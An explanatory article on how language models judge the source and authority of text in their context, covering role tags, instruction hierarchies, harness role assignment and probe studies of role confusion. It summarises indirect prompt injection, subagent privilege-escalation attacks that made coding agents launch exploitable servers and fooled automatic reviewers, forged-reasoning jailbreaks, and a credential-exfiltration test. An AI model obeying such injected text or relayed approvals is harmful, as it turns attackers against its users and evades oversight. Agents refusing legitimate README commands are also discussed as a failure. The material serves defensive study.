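# How Language Models Weigh the Origin and Authority of What They Read

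## What a language model reads besides the request

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Chatbots, search assistants and coding assistants are built on such models. The user's request is often a small part of what the model reads. The input may also include instructions from the company that built the product, web pages, files, dates, error messages and a record of the model's own earlier steps. Most of this is incidental context, meaning text other than the request that a model reads while doing a task.

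Every piece of incidental context raises the questions of how far the model should believe it and whether the model should follow any instructions it contains. People answer both largely from provenance, meaning where the text came from and who handled it along the way. The way text reaches a language model makes provenance easy to lose.

### One stream, divided by tags

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The model takes in the whole sequence of numbers, computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and starts again. This sequence is its only input, so trusted text can't arrive separately. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists system instructions, user queries, earlier dialogue, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning as parts of the sequence.

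A chat shown on screen as separate messages is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running open models. A short program, the chat template, writes the messages out one after another, separated by role tags that label text as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a textbook chapter on training chat models, describes the three traditional roles: "system" for standing instructions at the start of the conversation, "user" for the person's messages, and "assistant" for the model's replies. In the chapter's example, the system message asks for the style of a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template joins the two messages and adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues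 from there. Without that last marker, Hugging Face warns, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

A role tag is a convention that a model learns in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different role markers, and Hugging Face notes that using the wrong ones would make either model perform drastically worse. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) also reports that different model families use entirely different token sequences for the same role.

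According to Ye and colleagues, the user tag marks external text that may be hostile and needs a response. The assistant tag marks the model's own output, which it can trust and continue. Some models also have a tag for their private reasoning, and agents add one for tools, whose output the model should use but never obey. A tag therefore indicates both where a text came from and how much authority it has. Developers publish rules for authority, as in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which gives each instruction an authority level. But Ye and colleagues find that a text's style can override its tag inside the model.

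Tags are also coarse. A single tool tag can cover a project's own documentation, a stranger's web page and the output of a calculator. Not all systems assign roles in the same way. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for the inputs of such systems, allows tool results under the user role as well as the tool role. The user role does not always mean that a person typed the words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, shows the software adding a note about the current folder under the user role.

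### Retrieved documents and the agent loop

A model's knowledge stops changing when its training ends. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined the knowledge stored in a model's parameters with a searchable index of Wikipedia. Retrieval-augmented generation now means fetching documents to answer a question and placing them in the model's input. It suits material that no model could have learned in training. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, give a client's files and yesterday's news as examples.

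*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes the common form of the method. Software splits the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the chunks with the most similar vectors and inserts them into the prompt. The model plays no part in the choice. The software selects chunks that resemble the question, but resemblance doesn't show that a chunk's author knew the subject. The author and date may also be missing from the prompt unless the system stores them with the chunk. A chunk may also contradict another chunk or something the model learned in training. This is called a knowledge conflict, and the model has to resolve it with whatever clues are in the prompt.

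In that arrangement a designer has fixed the steps in advance. Tang and colleagues contrast it with an agent, where the model decides during the task whether to retrieve, what to retrieve and how often. An agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools and reading their results. "Acts" needs a qualification, because a model can only produce text, as Weber points out. The software around it, the harness, does the rest. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the loop runs like this:

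1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of available tools and the user's message.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder.
3. If the model requested a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of another call.

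An agent may make hundreds of tool calls to answer one request, and the output of each is added to the prompt. After a while, most of the prompt is tool output, much of it not written for the model. The prompt can also exceed the maximum length a model accepts. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. In an early implementation, the model wrote a summary, and the harness used it as the new input. A sentence from a stranger's web page could then reappear as part of the model's own words, without the label that marked it as tool output.

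### A failing test

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a small open-source invoicing program. The test checks the due date of an invoice issued on 31 January 2026 and payable in one month. It expects 28 February, and the program returns 2 March. While working, the agent reads six things.

| What the agent reads | What it is evidence of | What it may settle |
|---|---|---|
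| A README, the project's introductory file, with a command for running the tests | How the project's owners ran the tests when they wrote it | The project's working habits, as far as the user wants them kept |
| A code comment: the bank counts every month as 30 days | Why the programmer wrote the function this way | Nothing by itself |
| An issue comment, signed by a maintainer: the test is out of date, change it to 2 March | A maintainer's opinion, if the signature is genuine | What the project will accept, on the same condition |
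| The test file's modification date, which is yesterday | When the file last changed on this machine | Nothing |
| The test log | What the program returned in this run | Nothing |
| An error message: a library is missing, install it with this command | That the program did not find the library | Nothing; the command is a suggestion |

In *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026) list repository files, test output and package metadata among the things a software agent ordinarily reads, and add that these may be stale, incomplete, without authority, or plausible but wrong. The six pieces above support different conclusions. If the bank really counts 30 days, the code is right and the test is wrong, as the maintainer commented. But somebody seems to have edited the test yesterday, perhaps to correct it, although copying a project to a new machine can also reset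 its modification dates.

### Belief and obedience

Believing a text here means answering or acting as if it were true, and obeying it means doing something because the text contains a request for it. Belief should depend on the source's reliability, and obedience on its authority. Source reliability is how often a source's claims turn out to be true, while authority is the source's right to tell the model what to do or to settle a particular decision.

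A source's reliability is separate from its authority. The test log is about the most reliable thing the agent reads, but its contents carry no authority to instruct the agent. If the program had printed a line asking for the test's deletion, the log would record that line accurately, and the agent would still have no reason to delete anything. The user has every right to set the task but can be wrong about the facts. If the user says the bug must be in the tax module but the log points to the due-date function, a sensible agent looks at the due-date function. Authority also has a scope. A maintainer may decide which changes the project accepts, but that authority doesn't extend to the other files on the user's computer.

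Still, false information can misdirect a model even without a command. Sheng and colleagues describe an agent whose user asks it to upload a payment report to a certain address. During the task, the agent reads a false claim that a newer address has replaced this one, and it sends the report to the wrong place. An agent that had learned to ignore every command in its tool output could make the same mistake, because the claim alone would be enough to mislead it.

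An agent can trust what it reads too much or too little. It trusts too much if it accepts the maintainer's word without checking the signature, or runs the installation command merely because it appeared in an error message. It trusts too little if it dismisses the log as untrusted text and guesses at the cause of the failure, or refuses to run the tests because the command came from a README, even though the user wants the test fixed and the README contains the instructions for running it. Trusting too little does less damage than a malicious program would, but it leaves the user with an assistant that cannot do the job. Calibrated trust means relying on each source in proportion to its reliability and authority, which an agent cannot do by applying one rule to all tool output.

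### When data becomes an instruction

Kariyappa and Suh (2026) argue in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* that a filter cannot sort text into information and orders on arrival, because the same words can be either, depending on what the user has asked for. In their example, an outsider's email asks when a company will release its next model. If the user has asked the agent to summarise new emails, the question is something to report. If the user has asked it to respond to new emails, the question carries an implied directive to reply, which conflicts with a standing instruction to keep project details inside the company.

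In their notation, a message *m* in a context *C* has an instruction component and a data component. The instruction component, ψ_I(*m*, *C*), is the behaviour the message calls for, and it may be empty. The data component, ψ_D(*m*, *C*), is the content the model processes but does not act on. Both depend on *C*, so the message alone does not determine them.

This seems to conflict with the rule that a model should never obey tool output. One can reconcile the two by saying that the user gives the order to reply and the email only fills in the details. The same reasoning applies to the failing test. The maintainer's comment is data if the user asks for a summary of the discussion, but it gains delegated authority if the user says to do whatever the maintainer asks. Delegated authority is authority that a higher-ranking source gives to a file, tool or person that would otherwise have none.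 It is hard to decide how far that authority extends. A user who hands a bug report to an agent has presumably agreed to the steps needed to fix the bug, but not to sending passwords to whoever wrote the report.

Attackers can exploit that gap with an indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an agent will read while working. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the idea early on, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They write that researchers had until then assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing to it. With retrieval, an attacker can instead leave text on a web page, in an email or in a code repository and wait for somebody else's assistant to fetch it. They say retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions", and they compare processing untrusted text with running arbitrary code. In the invoicing project, anyone with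 an account might be able to comment on the issue and sign as a maintainer. The forged comment could match a genuine one word for word and differ only in its provenance.

### Source monitoring and epistemic vigilance

Studies of language models also borrow two ideas from research on how people keep track of who told them what. The first, source monitoring, means remembering where a piece of information came from. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, distinguish it from remembering the information itself, and credit the framework to Johnson and colleagues some three decades earlier. In that framework, as *Monitoring what is real* explains, people infer the source of a memory from its features, since memories carry no labels that state their source. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures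 may conclude that it was on the radio. The second idea, reality monitoring, is the special case of distinguishing what happened from what one imagined. People also infer sources from plausibility, which can mislead them when a source says something out of character. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of a reader who attributes a statement to a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics.

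The labels in a language model's input should make it easier for the model than for a person to identify where text came from. But a model that relies on style more than on labels is inferring the source from features, as a person does, and can likewise be misled by text that looks typical of a source. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the framework directly to models.

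Epistemic vigilance concerns what to do with a claim once its source is known or suspected. Humans depend on communication, so they risk being misinformed, by accident or on purpose. *Epistemic vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) proposes that people have a set of cognitive mechanisms for managing that risk. It emphasizes other people's interests and honesty more than their competence. *Under the Influence* (2026) applies the idea to language models that act as agents.

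A vigilant listener can examine the speaker or the content. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) lists what to consider about the speaker: who they are, what they stand to gain, the reputation they stake and how often they have been right. To examine the content, a listener compares the claim with what they already believe. The same work warns that rejecting a claim for how it sounds is the same failure as accepting it for that reason, because either way the claim goes unexamined. For the maintainer's comment, the agent can check the account behind the signature and whether a 30-day month would produce 2 March, which it does. A modification date has no motives to examine, so it is more useful to ask what could have set it.

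## Whose words count as instructions

The companies that train language models publish rules about whose instructions a model should follow. Many of these rules rest on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that determines which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow such a hierarchy. In a working agent, the harness also matters because it chooses the role tag for each piece of text the model receives.

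### The ranking and its rule for conflicts

Kariyappa and Suh, whose email example appeared above, define the hierarchy formally. Every message *m* has a privilege level ℓ(*m*), and the levels have a fixed order:

system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

The sign ≻ means "outranks", and history means the earlier turns of the conversation. A context *C* is a list of messages in order of time, each with its level. Let *I*(*C*) be the set of all the instruction components ψ_I(*m*, *C*) that are not empty. Each of them inherits the level of its message. The active instructions, which the model should follow, are then

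*A*(*C*) = *I*(*C*) \ { *i* ∈ *I*(*C*) : some *j* ∈ *I*(*C*) has ℓ_j ≻ ℓ_i and conflicts with *i* }

The rule removes every instruction in the context that conflicts with a higher-ranking one. In the email example, the company's ban on sharing project details is at the system level and the outsider's email is at the tool level, so the rule removes the email's implied request for a release date. The user's request to reply remains, so the model can still write back and decline to give the date.

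The rule has a gap if "conflict" means only a direct contradiction. Suppose a web page asks for an advertising link at the end of the answer, and no higher-ranking instruction forbids links. The request would stay active. Kariyappa and Suh therefore also count an instruction as conflicting with a higher one if following it would take the model outside the scope that higher-ranking sources have authorised. This excludes the link, but much of the difficulty is now in deciding what the scope includes. A user who asks for a bug fix, for example, rarely lists the commands an agent may run. The rule also leaves both instructions active when two of equal rank conflict.

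### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, has more levels. Root rules come from the document itself, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system messages rank next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the models, then those from users, and then guidelines, which are defaults that even an implied wish can override. If two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one prevails. Tool outputs and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. These rules are from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 that included small edits, but list no change to these rules.

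Having no authority is different from having the lowest rank. In Kariyappa and Suh's formula, a request in a tool result is a weak instruction that stays active until a stronger one conflicts with it. Under the Model Spec, the model first collects candidate instructions from the Spec and from the plain, unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It then discards any that conflict with an applicable higher instruction, that a later message has replaced, or that look like a mistake. A request in a tool result, such as a web page, is not a candidate unless a higher-ranking instruction gives it authority.

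Text in quotation marks or in data formats such as JSON and XML has no authority, even inside a developer's message, and neither do images or attached files. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks whether a quoted comment is spam. The comment promotes something called PUGCOIN and includes a claim, addressed to language models, that it is not spam. The model should still answer that the comment is spam.

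People often paste text without quotation marks, so the model should infer as best it can where the pasted material begins and treat it as quoted. In OpenAI's example, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for a summary, without noticing that the article ends with a request to search the user's email and forward the results. The model should write the summary and ask the user about that request before acting on it.

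The Spec also lets a higher-ranking source give such text authority, which can be limited. For example, a shop's developer might tell the model to adapt its style to a customer's quoted preferences but ignore anything in them that would change the substance of its behaviour. If the customer has asked for a thank-you at the end of each reply and any shipping discount they request, the model should include the thank-you but still charge the normal price for shipping.

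Nobody spells out such terms to a coding assistant. In October 2025 OpenAI added that a user may delegate authority implicitly. When someone asks for a new feature, they expect the assistant to act in line with the project's README and AGENTS files and with relevant code comments, although all of these reach it as tool output. OpenAI gives the model four ways to handle an instruction it finds there:

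- Ignore it if it is clearly unrelated to the task.
- Follow it if the user clearly intends it and the risk is low.
- Ask if the user might intend it but it could have serious side effects.
- Otherwise make a best guess, and state the assumption prominently in the final answer.

To decide how far to trust instructions in a file, the model should consider how much the user probably knows about the file and controls it. An AGENTS file checked into the current directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. Even when the user explicitly gives a source authority, that authority has limits. If a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, and those instructions include turning off two-factor authentication, the model should stop and check with the user. These are descriptions of intended behavior,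 and OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Claude's constitution

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 names three kinds of principal, or party whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Trust usually decreases in that order, but *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen et al., 2026), a study of coding agents, points out that Anthropic explicitly declines to make the ranking strict. For example, an operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them.

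Documents, search results and tool results are not principals, and Anthropic asks Claude to treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email full of instructions, Claude should not simply carry them out, though their presence may be relevant to what the user wants. Anthropic and OpenAI agree up to this point. The constitution also advises Claude on what to believe. Claude can reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and it should be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. Both arrive as tool results without any authority, so the advice distinguishes them only by reliability. OpenAI's comparison of the AGENTS file with the web page, by contrast, concerns which instructions to follow.

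One advantage of a ranked rule is that an attacker cannot raise a text's rank by writing it better. OpenAI relies on this when it tells models not to let lower-level content influence how they interpret higher-level rules, whether through commands, pleas or arguments. Developers can also predict and test the results of a ranked rule. Its drawback is that it gives the README and the random web page the same authority, because both are at the tool level.

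A model can use context to tell an ordinary setup step from a malicious instruction. But an attacker can disguise one as the other, and the model has to guess whether the user "clearly" intended it. OpenAI and Anthropic both combine ranking with judgment. OpenAI ranks sources and uses judgment for the exceptions, while Anthropic starts from judgment but still doesn't treat documents as principals. Ranking is more useful for actions where a mistake would be serious, and judgment is more useful for the many small instructions that a user would be annoyed to have to confirm.

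### The permission checker

Delegated authority can look like a reversal of the ranking, because a tool result seems to overrule a user. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, a set of tests for instruction conflicts, describe a system whose standing instructions require the assistant to follow the decision of an authenticated permission checker, which is a tool, before it carries out a user's request. If a user asks for a file and the checker denies permission, the assistant should withhold the file.

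The instruction comes from the system, which outranks the user. It amounts to "do this only if the checker approves", and the checker's result determines whether that condition is met. Without the instruction, no one would have to follow the checker's result. McCauley and colleagues write that enforcing the decision doesn't mean that tool outputs "intrinsically outrank user instructions".

Suppose the assistant opens a document that contains the sentence "the permission checker has approved this request". Like the checker's own output, the document arrives as a tool result, and its wording may match the checker's exactly. The sentence still has no authority, because the system delegated the decision to the checker, not to any text that mentions it. The model therefore has to know which tool call produced the text, and the tool tag alone may not show that. The example uses the word "authenticated"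 because something outside the text has to establish that the checker issued the decision.

### How the harness assigns roles

All these rules take the labels as given. In a coding agent, the harness attaches them, and harnesses do this differently. He et al. examined the prompts built by six harnesses and sorted the contents into three levels: tool, user, and "system-effective", which covers anything placed above ordinary user messages. The differences are clearest for project instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md, in which a project's owners write guidance for coding agents.

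| Material | Harness | Level at which the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Codex | User |
| CLAUDE.md | Claude Code | User |
| GEMINI.md | Gemini CLI | User |
| AGENTS.md | Kimi, OpenCode | System-effective |
| QWEN.md | Qwen Code | System-effective |
| A README that the agent opens with a file-reading tool | Any of the six | Tool |

A text's level of authority depends on how it enters the model's context. A file that the harness loads at the start arrives as an instruction at the user's level or higher, while an ordinary file that the agent opens itself arrives as tool output. The Model Spec discusses AGENTS files as tool output that the user has implicitly endorsed, and says the model should judge how far the endorsement goes. Codex loads the file under the user role, which largely settles that question in advance.

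Harnesses also rank these files. According to Plannotator's *How to write a good AGENTS.md*, a software vendor's guide, Codex gathers them from the project's top folder down to the current one, and the file closest to the current folder takes precedence. Claude Code combines a user's personal file with the project's files, and one file can import another. Adding an import line may therefore give text that somebody else maintains the authority of instructions.

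There are good reasons to give a project's owners such a channel. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the AGENTS.md format, recommends using the file for knowledge an agent cannot infer from the code, such as the fact that the obvious build command produces an incomplete program. It is less certain that these files help agents than that they influence them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* reports an experiment with several coding agents on established repair tasks and on newly collected issues from projects with such files. With the guidance, the agents explored more files and tested more thoroughly, but their success rate did not improve and the cost of running them rose by over 20%.

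### When text moves up a level

Roles can also change while an agent works. The harness may give a piece of content a higher privilege level in a later prompt than it had when it first entered the agent, which He and colleagues call instruction privilege escalation. This can happen even when no tag is forged and the model reads the genuine tags correctly.

Third-party text most often ends up in the user's role through a subagent, a second run of a model that handles part of the task. The main agent writes the assignment, and the harness delivers it to the subagent as a user message. If the main agent copied the assignment from a file, the file's words now arrive in the user's role. He et al. tested this on Codex with a repository containing a request to launch a server whose code plainly allowed strangers to run commands on the machine. The main agent inspected the code and refused when it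 read the request in a file, but when it passed the request to a subagent, the subagent started the server.

They repeated the test with an automatic reviewer, a separate model call that approves or blocks risky actions. The reviewer rated the launch as high risk but allowed it on the grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had not approved it, but the assignment included an acknowledgment of the risks, which the attacker had written and the main agent had passed on.

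The full experiment used 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a credential or deleting a database. Each time, a user asked the agent to set up a harmless to-do application from a repository that an attacker controlled. The malicious code was in plain view. He and colleagues first tried three known attack methods that left the text at the tool level, with ten attempts for each. These attacks achieved none of the goals on Claude Code, Codex and Kimi, one each on Qwen Code and OpenCode, and as many as seven on Gemini CLI. With delegation to a subagent, the attack achieved all 13 goals on all six harnesses, and did so again with automatic review switched on in the three that offer it.

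"All 13" means that each goal succeeded at least once in up to ten attempts. Without review, the success rate per attempt ranged from 31.7% on Claude Code to 100% on Codex. On Claude Code, the attack took about three attempts per goal, and the failed attempts broke down before the text reached the user role. Once the text reached that role, the attack succeeded at least 86% of the time on every harness.

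The user label probably explains much of this jump, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. The subagent receives only a short assignment, so it also lacks the surrounding files that might have made the main agent suspicious. A cleaner test would give the same subagent the same words under a tool tag. The main agent had already followed a suggestion from the repository when it delegated the work. Handing a setup step to a subagent looks like the kind of low-risk, relevant instruction that the Model Spec allows a coding assistant to follow. The harm came afterwards, when the harness gave the text to the subagent as a user message.

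Some models still resisted high-ranking instructions when they could see that the content was harmful. In a second experiment, He and colleagues got the agents to install a custom subagent whose standing instructions, at the system-effective level, told it to add harmful code to the application. When those instructions described the harm openly, Claude Code carried out none of the 13 goals, Codex and Kimi carried out 7 each, and OpenCode carried out all 13. When the instructions only told the subagent to call a separate script that contained the harmful part, every harness carried out all 13.

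Stored text can move to a higher level of authority in the same way. Some harnesses let an agent record a long-term goal or schedule a task, and later feed the recorded words back as a user message. A skill is an installable package of instructions for a type of job. Its description is placed at a level above the user's messages, and its body arrives as a user message when the agent invokes the skill. In tests of goals or scheduled tasks on three harnesses, He and colleagues achieved all 13 objectives each time. In Claude Code, the reviewer did not see the scheduled text that the working agent had received. Qwen Code handles goals more cautiously by reminding the agent that a goal exists and requiring it to fetch the wording through a tool call, which should keep the wording at the tool level.

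Anthropic's constitution addresses part of this problem. When an instance of Claude directs other instances, it has the role of an operator or user toward them. But if an agent relays an approval that it has no authority to grant, the approval counts only as a report that somebody approved. This rule is sensible for the server case. A subagent can apply it only if it can tell that its assignment contains a relayed approval, but the harness has presented the whole assignment as the user's own words.

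### The failing test under these rules

In the invoicing project, the agent can run the README's test command because the user wants the test fixed, the command is low risk, and both companies' rules allow it. But suppose an AGENTS.md file requires the full test suite after every change, and the user asks for only the one test. In Codex, both instructions have user-level authority, so the user's should prevail because it came later. In OpenCode, the file has a higher authority level than the user's message, so the agent may run the full suite against the user's wishes.

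The test log and the modification date contain no instructions, so a ranking of instructions doesn't apply to them. Anthropic's advice on established tools supports believing the log. It helps less with the date, which can be misleading even when the system clock and the file system work properly.

The code comment is harder to classify. OpenAI counts relevant code comments among the things a user implicitly wants followed, but this one contains no command, only the statement that the bank counts every month as 30 days. A careful programmer would still read it as a reason to leave the function alone, and neither company's rules establish whether such a reason should be treated as an instruction.

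The error message contains a command to install a missing library. The command is relevant to the task, and the user may well want it run. But installing a library means running other people's code, so whether the agent should run the command depends on the machine. OpenAI wants its models to behave differently in a disposable test environment than on a user's personal computer. On a personal computer, the agent should at least check that the project already lists the library, and ask the user if it doesn't.

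The issue comment leaves the most questions unresolved. It arrives as tool output, so its advice to change the test to 2 March has no authority by default. Following the advice would make the test pass, as the user literally asked, but it could also hide a real bug. Under the Model Spec, the agent should either ask or make its best guess and say clearly that it is guessing. Even if the user had delegated the decision to the maintainers, the agent could not use the ranking to determine whether one of them wrote the comment.

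## How a model recognises who is speaking

A model can follow a ranking of sources only if it can tell the sources apart. Role tags are meant to make this possible, but whether they do depends on how the model processes the text, which it does in a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations, and updates them using the activations of earlier tokens. A tag at the start of a message can therefore affect how the model represents every word that follows.

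Ye and colleagues compared the effect of the tag with the effect of style, which can override the tag. They use the term "role confusion" for a model treating text that imitates a role as if it had come from that role.

### Role probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to test what they encode. In real conversations, the user's messages carry user tags and tend to look like questions, while the model's reasoning carries reasoning tags and sounds like someone thinking aloud. A probe trained on these conversations to identify roles could therefore score well by detecting questions.

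Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in the tags for system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool. The words are the same in all five copies, so only the tag can help the probe tell them apart. They also discarded the activations of the tags themselves, so the probe had to rely on traces that a tag leaves in the text after it. Some chat formats place the final answer after the reasoning, so they added random filler text to even out the positions and keep the probe from using them.

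For a token *t* with activations *h_t*, the probe returns a probability for each role. The probability for private reasoning, often called chain of thought or CoT, is the token's CoTness:

CoTness(*t*) = P(CoT | *h_t*)

Userness, Toolness, Assistantness and Systemness work the same way. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it accurately classified new web text and identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, a kind of text it was not trained on.

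### A conversation about gardening

Ye and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses a short conversation about tomato growing with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, against 3% for the user's words and 5% for the model's answers. When they removed every tag, the reasoning still averaged 83%, even though the probe had learned only the effects of tags and its readings should have become uninformative. Finally, they placed the whole conversation inside a single user message. The reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness, although its tag now marked it as the user's words.

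The researchers conclude that the model has no separate internal features for text that is tagged as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning. The tags and the style both shift the model's activations in the same direction, and the style shifts them further.

One conversation is weak evidence, and gpt-oss-20b separates all the roles unusually well, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations. This time they wrapped everything in tool tags, which gave text from users the same mismatch as an indirect prompt injection written in a user's voice. The table gives the readings for the user-written text.

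| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Style outweighed tags in every model, and the models' own answers kept 85% to 98% Assistantness under tool tags. The tags did have some effect. On the Qwen model, for example, Toolness rose from 4.1% to 19.5%, but if tags alone determined the role, Toolness would be near 100% under tool tags and Userness near zero. In the invoicing project, the maintainer's comment arrives under a tool tag, but it is a short, direct request in everyday language, much like a message from the user.

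These percentages are a classifier's outputs and don't measure the model's confidence. The probe has to divide 100% among the roles it was trained on, so it cannot output "no role" for untagged text. A high reading means the activations resemble those a particular tag produces. Only a behavioural test can show whether the model also acts differently.

### Forged reasoning in another style

Ye and colleagues designed an attack that imitates a model's private reasoning. For each of 313 harmful requests from a standard test set, they had a second model write a passage in the style of the target model's reasoning, concluding that the request was permissible. They then added the passage to the user's message. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of the requests in ordinary tests, but complied with about 60% when the forged reasoning was added.

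The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Passages that allowed the request for absurd reasons, such as the user wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, and those that gave plausible reasons succeeded 63% of the time. A model that was weighing the passage as a stranger's claim should have resisted the absurd reasons more often than the plausible ones.

The rewriting experiment kept the argument and changed the style. When the second model reworded the forged passages in ordinary prose, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. A breakdown by feature on gpt-oss-20b shows which parts of the style mattered:

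| Change to the forged passage | CoTness | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Different pronouns | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Clipped fragments turned into full sentences | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewrite | 20% | 10% |

Across all 626 original and reworded passages, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest. The experiment shows that style affects compliance, since the researchers changed the style and compliance changed. The reason is less clear, because a full rewrite also alters how confident and final a passage sounds, and either could influence the model without any confusion about roles.

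### Claimed roles in agent tests

Users have no uniform style that could be removed, so when testing agents, Ye and colleagues kept an injected command fixed and varied the text around it. They asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a file of credentials, and they tried the command in 212 different wrappers. Some wrappers stated plainly who was speaking, some imitated the role markers of other models, and some indicated no role. Wrappers that attributed the command to a user made up 24% of the total, but all of the 5% that scored highest on Userness.

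Over 1,000 trials, the agent tried to send the file 2% of the time when the command's Userness was in the lowest group and 70% of the time when it was in the highest. Commands that claim to come from the user might succeed more often whatever Userness the probe measures, so Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that held the claimed role constant. The coefficient for Userness was 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30. If Userness runs from 0 to 1, an increase of 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by *e*^0.601, or about 1.8. The probe therefore measures something that predicts compliance beyond the claimed role, at least in this one model.

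### Task type and position as shortcuts

A model trained to separate roles can instead learn to recognise the wording of attacks. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that in the usual training and test data, attacks appear only in the user's messages. A model can then score well without using the role at all.

They tested this on a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on data that followed Wallace and colleagues' instruction hierarchy. A system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and an extra sentence told it to ignore that restriction. The model should follow the extra sentence only if it is in the system message, not the user's. The fine-tuned model refused 99.2% of the time when the sentence was in the system message and 99.8% when it was in the user's. Without the fine-tuning, the model refused 74% and 100% of the time, so it was less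 sensitive to the role after fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned two small open models on harmless examples in which the user's text could be either material for the system's task or a separate request. The models appeared to learn the distinction, but their output stayed largely the same when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. They had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared.

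Adding swapped examples to the training data largely removed that shortcut but revealed another. The model gave priority to whatever was closest to the start of the input. It had resisted every attack in a password-checking task, but it resisted fewer than half after the researchers put a few general remarks, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the real instruction in the system message. Changing only the position numbers, which mark each token's place in the input, had a similar effect. Training with a wide gap between the position numbers of system and user text reduced the model's reliance on both shortcuts. Wang and colleagues suspect that ordinary tags are too weak a signal, so the model learns to use whatever else happens to separate the roles.

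Ye and colleagues found a matching pattern in the activations of gpt-oss-20b. In scrambled conversations without tags, Systemness was close to 100% for the earliest tokens and fell steadily with position. It was only about 5% for a genuine, correctly tagged system message placed 100 tokens into the text.

Besides position, the markers between messages evidently affect which instruction a model follows, even if models don't use them as their developers intended. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and varied only their delivery, in almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. Of the replies that followed one of the instructions, between 72% and 95%, depending on the model, followed the first when both were in the same message. That share dropped to between 23% and 63% when the instructions were in separate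 messages.

Laddha and colleagues also compared a real role tag with a plain-text label. The two gpt-oss models followed an operator's policy placed last in about 88% of conflicts when it came in a developer message, that format's equivalent of a system message. They followed the same text in 54% to 63% of conflicts when it was labelled as the operator's policy but sent in a user message. Position and wording were the same, so the tag made the difference. But when the policy came first and the task was to call a tool or write a file, all 14 models followed it less often in the system or developer role than as labelled user text. The chat formats put the descriptions of the available tools beside the system message, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the role from that of the surrounding text.

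### Does role confusion cause the attacks to succeed?

Ye and colleagues say that style changes the role the model perceives, and that the perceived role changes what the model does. Their data also fit another account, in which style raises the probe's reading and separately makes the model more compliant. In that case, the reading would predict compliance without measuring its cause.

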